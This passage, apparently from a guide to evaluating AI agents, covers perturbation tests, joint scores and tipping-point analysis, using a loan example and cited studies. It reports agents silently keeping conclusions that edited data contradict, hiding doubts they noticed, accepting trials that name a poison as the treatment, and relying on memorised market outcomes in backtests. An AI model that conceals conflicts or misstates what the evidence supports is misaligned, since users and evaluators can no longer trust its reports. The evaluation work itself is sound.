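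4. **Check that the file makes sense as a whole.** A 40% fall in income looks like a typing error if every tenant still pays the old rent. The reference rule can't detect this, because it reads only two numbers, and it would equally have passed the edits that produced impossible patients in Turk's study. Someone who knows the field should read a sample of the files, preferably without knowing which ones the evaluator edited.

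5. **Remove anything that reveals the edit.** After one agent found a swap through a leftover file name, Zhang and Li passed every version through the same program. It deleted stored summaries, which would still have shown the original evidence, and set the timestamps in the compressed files to zero. The original files went through it too, since otherwise the agent could have recognised an edited version by its formatting. For a loan file, the evaluator should look at tracked changes, modification dates and names such as "income_cut_40".

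6. **Record the expected outcome before running the agent.** The record should give the correct conclusion, the value of each derived quantity and how much rounding error is acceptable. Otherwise, an evaluator who sees an unchanged conclusion can too easily decide afterwards that the edit was decisive, or that it was too subtle to count.

These steps limit what an evaluator can test. Zhang and Li could use only a small share of the single-cell benchmark's questions, and only four of the ten public problems in the genetics benchmark had an edit with an exactly known effect. They built and checked each version by hand. The questions that remain are probably more clear-cut than most scientific work, so an agent's results on them may not carry over to questions that need more judgement.

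### What an evaluator without expertise can use

The simplest option is to state the rule in the agent's instructions, as in the loan example. The test then measures whether the agent applies that rule to the file it has, not whether it would make a sensible loan. An agent that follows the rule here might still write templated memos when the instructions just ask for its professional opinion.

Another option is synthetic data with a planted effect. The evaluator might write a program that generates sales figures in which a price cut raises sales by 12%. Changing the 12% to zero or −12% creates a new version with a known answer, and every figure in the data changes consistently. However, the agent has little to remember about an invented dataset, so it may behave better than it would on a familiar subject. The data can also be too hard, as Zhang and Li's synthetic problems usually were for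 the Claude agents. An expert still has to make sure that a competent analyst could find the planted effect.

An expert can also write relations that other people reuse. Terragni stresses that a relation has to be defined only once, and a program can then apply it to any number of cases. A lending officer might write that if income falls by some percentage and nothing else changes, the ratio must fall by the same percentage. An assistant could then test hundreds of files without knowing the correct decision for any of them. In *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, Poon, Kuo and colleagues propose metamorphic testing for a similar group, people who build spreadsheets without technical training.

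The expert has to say where each relation applies. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should leave the answer unchanged for questions about buildings, where "tallest" and "highest" mean the same thing, but may not for film reviews, where the synonym may be stronger than the original word. Chen, Cheung and Yiu's original report noted that the method generally requires knowledge of the problem's domain. Zheng and colleagues describe how language models can suggest relations from documents and code, which may save the expert time. However, a plausible but false relation causes false alarms on every file, so the expert should approve each relation before anyone uses it.

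Some judgements are still hard to delegate, such as whether a professional would question the new figure before using it. For these, it makes sense to have an expert work through a small sample of the edited files. If the expert also keeps the original conclusion, the evaluator should find out why before blaming the agent.

### Why null and decisive edits need a joint score

Even a sound decisive edit can't show on its own that an agent follows the evidence. Suppose an agent remembers the bank's original test file from training, approves that exact file, and declines any file that differs from it. This agent passes every decisive edit, because "decline" is the right conclusion each time. But it would also wrongly decline if the evaluator only reordered the tenants.

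Let s be the share of null edits after which an agent keeps its conclusion, and c the share of decisive edits after which it switches to the correct new one. A simple joint score is

J = s + c − 1

| Agent | s | c | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the bank's rule | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Approves every file | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Approves only the file it remembers | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Changes its conclusion half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

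The last three agents all score zero because each agent's probability of changing its conclusion, q, doesn't depend on the edit. This means s = 1 − q and c = q, so J is zero for every q. With a plain pass rate, however, the agent that declines every altered file would score 90% on a test with 90 decisive edits and 10 null ones.

Loan decisions are especially easy to pass this way because there are only two possible conclusions, so when the correct one changes, any switch is right. On a question with four options, an agent that switched at random would pick the newly correct option only a third of the time. Random switching can't explain why the Claude agents on Zhang and Li's single-cell questions kept their answer after 98% of null edits and followed 61% of reversals (J = 0.59).

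Stability on its own is just as uninformative, because a model that recommended a clinic visit for every patient would lose no accuracy on edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. Among the models that Gourabathina and colleagues tested, MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the unedited cases but lost only 1.3 points on the edited cases where the physicians' majority answer didn't change.

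Even the joint score can miss a templated conclusion if the null edits are very different from the decisive ones. For example, an agent might decline any property whose income fell from the previous year. It would still approve the loan when the evaluator reorders the tenants and decline it after the 40% cut, so it would score a perfect J without calculating a ratio. But it would also decline the loan after the 10% cut, even though the ratio of 1.8 still justifies approval. The best comparison for a decisive edit is therefore a smaller edit to the same figure that should not change the conclusion.

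## Whether prior knowledge justifies keeping a conclusion

A decisive edit can be technically sound but hard to believe. Suppose the loan is for a famous office tower that the agent knows is full of well-paying tenants, and the evaluator cuts the tower's reported income by 40%. If the agent still approves the loan, it may have good reason to think the new figure is wrong.

A good biologist who saw RHO, a rod-cell gene, most active in cones would also suspect a labelling error, as Sonnet 5 did, and would be right about Zhang and Li's file. An agent that accepted every file's labels would have passed their test, but it would be a liability in a laboratory where people sometimes mix up samples.

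The opposing argument is that a user who asks for an analysis of new data can already look up the textbook answer. If the agent returns that answer whenever the data conflict with it, the user can never learn anything surprising from the data. So an agent asked what a dataset shows should report that, even if it thinks the dataset is wrong.

### How sure the agent has to be

Some arithmetic helps to show when distrust is reasonable. Let p be the probability that the agent's prior belief is true and e the probability that the data are defective. To keep things simple, assume that sound data always show the truth and defective data always show the opposite. Once the data contradict the belief, the odds that the belief is true are

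p/(1 − p) × e/(1 − e)

These odds are better than even only if 1 − p is less than e, so the agent should keep its belief only if the belief is less likely to be wrong than the data.

Suppose one dataset in 100 has a mix-up of this kind. If the chance that the textbooks are wrong about RHO is one in 10,000, the odds are still about 100 to 1 in favour of rods. But if the agent is only 90% sure that the tower's ratio is above 1.25, and one loan file in 100 has such an error, the probability that the ratio is really above 1.25 falls to about 8%. The agent should then decline the loan or ask someone to check the figure. (All these numbers are invented.)

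Odds as high as 100 to 1 justify a claim only about eyes, not about which cell type has the highest RHO reading in the file. A question can be about either, and some of Zhang and Li's questions are ambiguous. The one about PECAM1 asks which marker "was used to identify endothelial cells" in a human tendon. The biologists who published the study did use PECAM1, so an agent that still answered PECAM1 after the swap in their file was arguably right about the literal question.

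This excuse only goes so far, because most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned the conflict.

### What agents can answer without the data

An evaluator can find out how much an agent already knows by running a no-data baseline, which means asking the question without the files. When Zhang and Li gave the Claude agents only the question and a short background, the agents answered 83% of the 18 single-cell questions correctly, compared with 95% when they had the data. Without the background, they still answered 78% correctly, so most of the answers came from what they already knew about the question. On questions about marker genes, the agents were right 96% of the time without opening a file.

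When the baseline is high, a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent analyzed the data. The agent may still have used the data, since it can check an answer it already knows.

It is also unclear whether agents ignore reversed evidence because they know the original answer. A comparison of the Claude models suggests that they do. Sonnet 5 had the highest no-data accuracy (89%) and followed the fewest reversals, while Haiku 4.5 had the lowest (74%) and followed the most. But Zhang and Li found no such effect when they compared individual runs. Agents followed the reversal in 62% of runs where their no-data answer had been correct and in 57% of the others.

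That second comparison is weaker than it looks because the 57% depends heavily on one doubtful question. Most of the wrong no-data answers came from three questions. Every Claude run followed the reversal on two of them, but none did on the third, the ambiguous question about disease activity.

Shuffling the data gives a similar baseline. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested agents that choose which genetic or molecular experiment to run next. Randomly shuffling the results of earlier experiments did not affect the agents' performance, so the agents were evidently relying on what they already knew. This doesn't seem to hold for language models in general. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that hiding the results lowered the performance of every language model tested on a similar task.

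### Hiding the gene names

Zhang and Li's best test of the role of prior knowledge took that knowledge away while leaving the evidence in place. For ten questions about genes, they replaced every gene name with a meaningless code such as G21386, using the same codes in the files, the question and the options. They also deleted columns that an agent could have used to look up the names. They left out the RHO question because it identifies the gene by its function, so it would have been unanswerable without the names. The reference calculation still supported the same option on every version of the files.

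| Agent | Correct without data, real names | Correct without data, codes | Followed the reversal, real names | Followed the reversal, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 90% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | 97% | 37% | 43% | 97% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 3% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87% | 30% | 53% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 87% | 27% | 53% | 87% |
| All Claude agents | 87% | 27% | 58% | 93% |

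When codes replaced names, the Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. Their accuracy with the original data barely changed (94% with names and 91% with codes), so they could still do the analysis. They also followed 93% of the reversals, up from 58%.

This is strong evidence that the agents could read the reversed data. So when they kept the old answer to a question with real names, it was probably because of something they knew or assumed about the genes.

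However, the experiment can't show how the agents used that knowledge. An agent that recognises PECAM1 might answer from memory and hardly look at the data. It might instead measure the gene carefully, see an absurd result and sensibly conclude that the file is corrupt. Or it might rule out the other options because it knows which cells they mark. Hiding the names prevents all three, so the rise to 93% doesn't distinguish careless recall from reasonable distrust.

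The codes may also change how an agent approaches the task, because a question about G21386 looks like pure calculation. Zhang and Li accept that the codes remove other cues along with the prior knowledge, and claim only that prior knowledge is an important explanation. One question remained easy without data because the models recognised the study from its background. Leaving that question out makes little difference, as the share of reversals followed still rises from 54% to 93%.

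The bank's evaluator could do the same by replacing the tower's name and address with a code. If the agent approves the 40% file with the name and declines it without the name, its approval depended on the name. The evaluator would still have to decide whether the name was a good reason to approve the file.

### What an "insufficient data" option fixes

Some of the agents' unsupported answers came from the format of the test. After Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2, Sonnet 5 reported that the gene was missing and called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation", but the test still required it to choose a cell type, and it chose the official answer. When the list included the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", it chose that instead.

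Adding this option reduced the credit that the Claude agents earned after a withdrawal for the old answer from 77% to 31% across the 18 questions.

The remaining 31% came disproportionately from marker-gene questions, where agents still worked out the missing gene by elimination. Haiku 4.5's credit for the old answer fell to 9%, but Sonnet 5's was still 48%.

The "insufficient" option had much less effect on reversals, where credit for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%. This isn't surprising, because reversed data does support an answer, though the agent may not believe it. Such an agent needs a way to say that the file supports cones but that it thinks the file is wrong. Neither version of the test had an option for this, although an agent could mention it in the short statement of evidence that accompanied its answer.

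### When following the evidence is unsafe

Agents can also make the mistake of trusting their prior knowledge too little, which in medicine can be worse than trusting it too much. The study that introduced MedCounterFact, a set of medical questions with deliberately altered evidence, tested for this mistake in January 2026.

They started from questions that ask whether one treatment leads to better or worse outcomes than another, each with summaries of the relevant clinical trials. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and summaries with a made-up word, a real treatment for another condition, an everyday object or a poison. This produced 809 altered cases. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small open models, had to answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

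The models mostly accepted the altered trials and gave the answer that the original trials had supported. When the treatment was a poison and the trials were supplied, up to 80% of responses showed no awareness that anything was wrong. An instruction to be sceptical had little effect, and the models still generally answered "uncertain" less than 40% of the time.

In one case, the word "ladder" replaced the name of the treatment in some HIV trials. Llama 3.1 8B concluded that offering patients a ladder increased the number who started taking HIV drugs. Its answer defined "ladder" as starting the drugs on the day of the test, so the model may have treated the word as the name of a programme. Conclusions about the poisons are harder to excuse this way.

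These responses would get full marks on a test that scores agents only on whether they follow the supplied evidence. But a doctor who read a trial in which mustard gas improved survival should not start recommending it. This is a serious problem for the first view, that an agent has failed if it keeps its old conclusion after a decisive edit.

But "higher" is arguably a correct report of what the altered trials found, which was the question. The answer is dangerous because it lacks a warning. A good response would report the trials' result and add that the substance is a poison, so something must be wrong with the trials or the summaries.

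The experiment doesn't show that models generally prefer evidence to memory. When GPT-5-mini was asked, without any trials to read, whether mustard gas reduced HIV transmission, it answered that the risk was lower and explained the benefits of zidovudine, a real HIV drug. The model seems to have overlooked the words "mustard gas" and answered a more familiar question. The models in the experiment are also older or smaller than the agents Zhang and Li tested, and those agents often resisted implausible data. A language model judged whether each response showed awareness of the problem, though it agreed with human labels in 90% of a sample of 70.

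### Trading agents that may remember the market

In finance, prior knowledge can be illegitimate. Developers often backtest a trading agent, running it on past market data to see how much money it would have made. A model trained on later news may remember what happened next, which no trader could have known at the time. That memory makes the agent look skilled in the test but won't help it trade in the future. By contrast, what an agent knows about RHO will still be true in the next experiment.

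*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents for this problem, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared the agents' total returns over six months in 2021 and six months in 2024, when the market rose by similar amounts (13.79% and 13.35%). Their returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the later period.

A separate test measured whether models remembered the market, using 2,000 questions about prices and events from January 2022 to June 2023. For example, a model had to come within 1% of NVIDIA's closing price on a given day to get full marks. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 averaged 85% on prices and 93% on the effects of events. The test is in effect a no-data baseline, and the scores show that the models could have relied on memory in a backtest of that period.

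To test whether the agents did so, Li and colleagues edited the market information for ten well-known stocks at 30 important moments each, again from January 2022 to June 2023. They changed or removed news events, replaced prices with averages or random movements, and altered financial indicators. They then calculated three measures:

- Prediction consistency is the share of predictions that stayed the same after the edit.
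- Confidence invariance is 1 minus the average change in the agent's confidence, counting only the predictions that stayed the same.
- The input dependency score measures how far the agent's probabilities for the possible predictions moved. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical.

| Agent | Prediction consistency | Confidence invariance | Input dependency score |
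|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| QuantAgent | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| FinAgent | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| FinCON | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| TradingAgents | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Li and colleagues treat every unchanged prediction as a sign of memory, so they are wrong to claim that high consistency "proves" that the agents mainly recite memorised patterns. Removing one earnings report may be too small a change to alter a sensible trader's prediction. An agent that always predicted a rise would also get a perfect consistency score of 1 without remembering anything.

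The agents also seem to have responded to some of the edits. When TradingAgents kept its prediction, its confidence still moved by 0.30 on average. Some of that may be random variation, but an agent that was only repeating what it remembered would be unlikely to change its confidence so much.

The fall in returns is better evidence of memory, but it too could have other causes. The agents' designers may have tuned them to earlier markets, and two six-month periods can differ in many ways even if the market rises equally in both. Together, the results make it likely that memory inflated the backtests, but they don't show how many of the unchanged predictions came from memory.

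Li and colleagues also propose FactFin, a system in which the model writes a trading strategy as code. FactFin keeps its prediction after only 24% to 34% of edits. But it selects strategies partly for low consistency, so this figure mostly shows that the selection worked. A strategy that reacted to every edit, including meaningless ones, would look just as good by this measure.

Other researchers have instead tried to stop agents from using their memory, much as Zhang and Li did with gene names. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) hides companies' identities, on the grounds that visible stock symbols make it impossible to tell memorisation from understanding. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) also tests replacing company names with placeholders. Its standard prompt already tells the agent to use only the data provided and no knowledge of later events, which explicitly rules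 out relying on a remembered outcome.

### Explained refusal and silent persistence

An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by settling in the task itself whether outside knowledge may override the evidence. For the tower, the instructions might take one of two forms:

- **File only:** "Apply the 1.25 rule to the figures in this file, even if you doubt them. List any figure you doubt."
- **Judgement allowed:** "Recommend whether to lend. You may set aside a figure if you have good reason, but state the figure and your reason."

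The agent also needs somewhere to report a conflict. The simplest way to provide this is to ask separately what the file supports, what the agent recommends, and why the two differ if they do. An agent that distrusts the 40% cut can then report that the file supports "decline" without endorsing it.

An unchanged conclusion can be an explained refusal or silent persistence. In an explained refusal, the agent reports what the new evidence supports, refuses to adopt that conclusion and gives a reason the user can check. In silent persistence, it keeps the old conclusion without mentioning the conflict.

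| Memo after the 40% cut | File only | Judgement allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio is 1.2, so decline | Correct | Acceptable |
| The ratio is 1.2, so the rule says decline, but the income contradicts the tower's published accounts and someone should check it | Correct | Correct |
| The ratio is 1.2, but approve, because the published accounts show a higher income | Failure, though the user can see why | Depends on the reason |
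| Approve, with no mention of the conflict | Failure | Failure |

The last memo fails under both instructions because the bank needed to know that the ratio was 1.2. With the third memo, the bank can still look up the published accounts and overrule the agent. Sonnet 5's answer about RHO was like the third memo.

If the task didn't say whether outside knowledge was allowed, as in many benchmarks, it would be unfair to count it as a plain failure when an agent keeps its conclusion and explains why. The evaluator should report such cases separately and have an expert judge the reasons.

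The evaluator should credit an explanation only if it gives the figure from the file and a specific reason to doubt it, such as a conflict with the published accounts. "This seems unusual" isn't enough. The evaluator should also check for the selective distrust that Zhang and Li complained about, for example by raising the income by 40% in another run. If the agent accepts a surprising rise without comment but questions a surprising fall, it is probably defending its approval.

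Agents often notice a conflict and fail to report it. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult research questions on which the underlying model was confident of a wrong answer. On one set of questions, an agent running GPT-5 admitted at least some uncertainty in 1.6% of its wrong final answers, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did so in 13.9%.

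When Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts, these figures rose to about 61% for both agents, so the agents could report doubts much more often than they usually did. But the GPT-5 agent's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%, and most of the other agents also became less accurate when they admitted more uncertainty. The researchers didn't test whether chance could explain these losses.

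Their measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that attached the same warning to everything would score 100%. For the loan agent, the evaluator should also count how often the agent reports a conflict in the original file, where there is none. A warning is useful to the bank only if it appears much more often after the income has changed than before.

The instruction also changes what the evaluator measures. An agent that explains its refusals when told to name conflicts may persist without explaining why when it isn't given that instruction. If the bank wants the behaviour it saw in the test, it should give the agent the same instruction in ordinary work.

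## Using several perturbations to find where the conclusion should switch

Even when an agent has clear instructions for handling a figure it doubts, the evaluator still has to decide how much to change that figure. If the evaluator tests only one size of change, some very different agents will look the same.

Suppose the bank is comparing three agents. One follows the rule and declines any loan with a ratio below 1.25. A lenient agent calculates the ratio correctly but uses its own cut-off of 1.1. A templated agent approves everything.

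| Fall in income | Ratio | Correct conclusion | Rule-following agent | Lenient agent | Templated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 20% | 1.6 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 30% | 1.4 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 35% | 1.3 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 40% | 1.2 | Decline | Decline | Approve | Approve |
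| 50% | 1.0 | Decline | Decline | Decline | Approve |

An evaluator who tries only the 20% cut can't tell the three agents apart by their conclusions, because all three rightly approve. The 40% cut alone shows that two agents are wrong, but not that they are wrong for different reasons. The lenient agent passes if the evaluator tries only the 50% cut. Using the 40% and 50% cuts together distinguishes all three agents.

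The bank can still use the ratios that the lenient agent calculates, but the templated agent's approvals are useless whatever the ratio.

If the original ratio is r and an agent's cut-off is k, the agent switches once income has fallen by more than

1 − k/r

This is 37.5% for the bank's minimum of 1.25 and 45% for the lenient agent's 1.1. Each result also narrows down k, since an agent that approves at 1.2 and declines at 1.0 has a cut-off between the two.

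### Agents with a cut-off of their own

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured this difference in 44 open models. They asked whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule gave each question an evidence score ΔU, the number of steps by which the tool would bring the room closer to normal. The correct answer is "yes" if the score is above zero. They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

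P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The slope a measures the model's sensitivity, or how well it separates good uses of a tool from bad ones. The crossing point τ is its criterion, the score at which half of the model's answers are "yes". The lenient loan agent's curve would be steep but cross in the wrong place, while the templated agent's would be flat.

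Dong and colleagues could estimate the criterion well for 21 models run without extended reasoning, and 18 of them said "yes" less often than the rule warranted. Size didn't determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. The first said "yes" too rarely and the second said it too often.

The models responded to whether the score was positive or negative but hardly at all to its size. Any positive score makes "yes" correct, so the weak response to size is a less clear fault than two others. Models often approved tools that would overshoot and leave the room no better, and the median model approved helpful tools only about half the time. For nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached half, so their crossing points come only from the fitted curve.

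Some of the reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested for this by also asking whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. The preference accounted for most of the reluctance in four of the 16 models they checked. An evaluator can do the same by sometimes asking the loan agent whether the bank should decline the loan.

Changing the stated rule is another way to test whether an agent follows it. If the bank raises its minimum to 1.5, the tipping point falls to 25%, and the agent should decline after a 30% cut, where it previously accepted. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports a similar test in which open models had to answer or abstain. The prompt stated the probability that the answer was correct and a threshold for giving it. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the thresholds that the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3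 models actually used rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and those of the Tulu 3 models fell.

The models responded about five times as strongly to the threshold when the prompt contained the numbers without a question, so an agent that passes a test on the bare rule may still misapply it to a real file. However, the Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models' own confidence in the answer also affected their responses, so some apparent failures to apply the threshold may come from discounting the stated probability.

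### Placing the edits

The evaluator should calculate the tipping point first and then put one edit on each side of it. For the loan file, cuts of 35% and 40% work well. With edits much closer to the tipping point, rounding can change the decision. A 37.6% cut gives a ratio of 1.248, and an agent that rounds this to 1.25 will approve the loan.

The gap should also allow for any doubt about the rule. Counting the $15,000 management fee as a cost, for example, moves the tipping point from 37.5% to 34.5%. An evaluator who isn't sure whether to count it should use 30% and 40% instead, where the conclusion is the same either way.

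It also helps to include a positive control, a case that is certain to produce a response if the test works. A 90% fall leaves $50,000 of income to cover $250,000 of payments. If an agent approves even this loan, the evaluator should first check the log to confirm that the agent opened the edited file. If it did, a lenient cut-off is not a sensible explanation for the approval.

But extreme edits can be hard to believe. Aarnes and Setty (*NumPert*, 2025) altered the numbers in true claims so that the accompanying evidence contradicted them. GPT-5 correctly rejected 89% of the claims with a random new number but only 33% of those with a percentage made negative. Many models treated the minus sign as a typo. A 90% fall in income therefore needs an explanation in the file, such as a letter from the main tenant giving notice.

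Changing a second input shows whether the agent is following the ratio or only income. Payments would have to rise by more than 60% to bring the ratio below 1.25. The evaluator can also cut income and payments by the same percentage, which leaves the ratio at 2.0.

Finally, some edits should push the conclusion in the opposite direction. An agent with a habit of declining loans on run-down buildings will pass every test if the evaluator only makes its files worse. To catch it, the evaluator can start with a file in which income just equals the payments and raise the income by 30%.

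| Edit | New ratio | Correct conclusion | Agent that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut income by 35% | 1.3 | Approve | One with too strict a cut-off |
| Cut income by 40% | 1.2 | Decline | One with too lenient a cut-off, or a template |
| Cut income by 90% | 0.2 | Decline | One that approves from a template |
| Raise payments by 70% | 1.18 | Decline | One that looks only at income |
| Cut income and payments by 40% | 2.0 | Approve | One that declines whenever income falls |
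| Raise income by 30% in a file with a ratio of 1.0 | 1.3 | Approve | One that declines weak properties by habit |

### Tipping-point analysis in medicine

Medical statisticians use a series of changes like this to deal with missing data. When patients drop out of a clinical trial, the main analysis often assumes that they did about as well as similar patients who stayed, which the data can't confirm. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes a tipping-point analysis, in which researchers make the assumed outcomes progressively worse until the trial's conclusion changes. If the conclusion changes only under assumptions that no doctor would believe, the missing data don't seriously threaten it.

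Sometimes a formula gives the answer directly. *Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy*, a report on a diabetes trial called TriMaster, uses one based on the measured effect τ, its standard error SE and the fraction f of patients with missing data. If the effect among the missing patients differs by Δ, the overall effect shifts by fΔ. A positive effect stops being significant at the 5% level when it falls to 1.96 standard errors, so

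τ + fΔ = 1.96 × SE, which gives Δ = (1.96 × SE − τ)/f

With invented figures of τ = 3, SE = 1 and f = 0.1, Δ is −10.4. The treatment would need a strong opposite effect among the missing patients to overturn the result.

*The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum* gives an example with real numbers, though from drug-safety reports rather than a trial. The researchers found one feature less often in one group of reports than in another. To test whether poor record-keeping could explain the difference, they assumed that some reports in the first group had left the feature out, and increased the number of such reports step by step.

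| Reports changed | Share of the group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.1% | A simple test was no longer significant (p = 0.051) |
| 20 | 4.5% | The adjusted 95% interval first included no difference |
| 35 | 7.9% | The feature was equally common in both groups |
| 41 | 9.2% | The adjusted estimate showed no difference |

The tipping point was nearly three times as high for the last conclusion as for the first. An evaluator therefore has to decide which conclusion should switch. An agent that can recommend "approve with conditions" has two tipping points, so the evaluator needs edits around both.

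Researchers can also vary two assumptions together, as in the evoke and evoke+ trials in Alzheimer's disease, much as the loan evaluator varies income and payments. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* found a median of only three scenarios per trial in sensitivity analyses of this general kind, with a range of one to 48. Only two of the nine trials that shifted the missing outcomes by a set amount gave any reason for the amount.

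As with multiverse analysis, the comparison with agents is limited because the researchers' software always redoes the calculation. The researchers also use the method to find where the conclusion will change, whereas the loan evaluator already knows where it should.

### Searching for the smallest change that matters

If no rule gives the tipping point, the evaluator can at least find where the agent switches. The quickest way is to keep halving the range. Suppose the lenient agent approves the original file and declines when there is no income. The evaluator tries cutting income by 50% (decline), then 25% (approve), 37.5% (approve), 43.75% (approve) and 46.875% (decline). After these five runs, the switch must lie between 43.75% and 46.875%.

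An expert can then judge whether that switch point is reasonable. Halving works only if the agent switches once. A single chance error also sends the search into the wrong half, so the evaluator should repeat the runs near the switch.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason not to rely on an agent's own answer about how far income has to fall before it would decline, although asking would be easier. In one task, models guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 from the person's age and education. The researchers ran all 1,920 combinations to map where each model's answer changed, then asked the model for an edit that would change its answer.

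When the models could suggest any edit, 97% of their suggestions worked on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, only 36% did, usually because the edit was too small. The models' large edits weren't very informative. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the biggest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time.

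When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, its answers were unstable only near the boundary, so chance doesn't explain the failures. All seven models are now old. The evaluator can avoid the problem altogether by running the edited files.

### A test that asks models to write their own edits

In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) used a similar request to test medical reasoning. They gave each of six models 150 medical exam questions. After answering a question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make another listed option correct, then answer the new version. The attempt counted as valid if the model switched to that option and the change was plausible and limited.

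One valid attempt involved the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient weighing 50 kg. The dose is 60 ml/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/ml = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B raised the weight to 100 kg and correctly changed its answer to 3,000 units. This is good evidence that the model responded to the content, because anyone can check the new answer with the formula.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 57.3% of the invalid ones, the model's answer stayed the same, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored decisive evidence. In one case, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man with an inflamed bowel to a woman and kept its answer about the most specific finding. The mistake was in the edit, because the patient's sex was no reason to change that answer.

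The test therefore measures whether a model can invent a decisive edit more than whether it responds to one. The task may also be impossible in some cases, because the researchers always chose the first option that differed from the model's answer, and there may be no small change to the patient that would make that option correct. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced valid edits only 10.0% of the time. A model can therefore be good at answering questions and poor at writing valid edits, but this result is little evidence of how it would handle a sound edit written by someone else.

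Language models also judged whether the edits were plausible, and no clinician checked them. GPT-4o mini made most of these judgements and was one of the six models tested.

A second part of the study added a patient's race and sex to the start of each case, and 20.3% of answers changed. These additions were meant to be irrelevant, but some contradicted the case that followed. One introduced a 45-year-old man before the case described a 25-year-old woman. The models also ran with a setting that allows random variation, so the 20.3% does not isolate the effect of presentation.

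### When the answer switches back

If an agent approves the loan after a 20% cut, declines it after 30% and approves it again after 40%, no cut-off on the ratio can explain its answers. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a basic check whether a model becomes more likely to choose an answer as the evidence increasingly favours it.

A reversal can be due to chance, which the evaluator can check by rerunning the same files. The 30% file may also contain some other problem, such as a vacancy. If the agent declines at 40% and 50% but approves at 90%, it may have taken the extreme figure for a mistake.

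The correct conclusion can also reverse as the perturbation grows. A bank might accept a moderate rise in income but refuse to lend on a sudden tripling until an auditor has checked it. The evaluator should work out the correct conclusion for each perturbation before treating a reversal as an error.

Partial information can have this effect even when the method is sound. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports that partial evidence lowered accuracy on a planning task below the no-evidence level, while full evidence raised it by 13 to 15 percentage points in both models tested. Filler text made no difference, so the models were responding to the content of the evidence, not the amount of text. In the loan test, a file that lists only half the tenants might mislead an agent more than a file that lists none.

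Reversals are harder to interpret when the strength of the evidence is unclear than when the evidence is a number, such as a ratio of 1.2. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varied how confidently a user stated an opposing opinion on moral questions. In four of the nine models that responded to such opinions, the effect did not grow steadily with the user's confidence. In GPT-5-mini, for example, it was largest when the user was moderately confident. That might be a quirk of the wording, or the model might reasonably give less weight to a very confident user.

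### Evidence that should not change the answer

A steady response isn't enough to show good use of evidence either. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked twelve models whether a stock's price would be higher in ten trading days. They could give a probability, search the web or decline to answer because nobody could know. Aggarwal counts declining as the only correct response, since short-term price movements are close to a coin flip.

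The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% with a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a separate test with seven models and cryptocurrency prices, the rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. On Aggarwal's view, the correct conclusion never switches in the series, even though the increases look like healthy responses to stronger evidence.

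Aggarwal then replaced figures in the panel with the same asset's figures from other dates. The new panels were consistent enough that a model could not have detected the change.

| What the models saw | Forecasts, all twelve models | Forecasts, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Short panel, real figures | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full panel, six indicators replaced | 38.3% | 51.4% |
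| Full panel, every figure replaced | 36.8% | 40.3% |

The short panel is a limited baseline. Aggarwal sometimes describes it as no panel, but it contains prices and two indicators.

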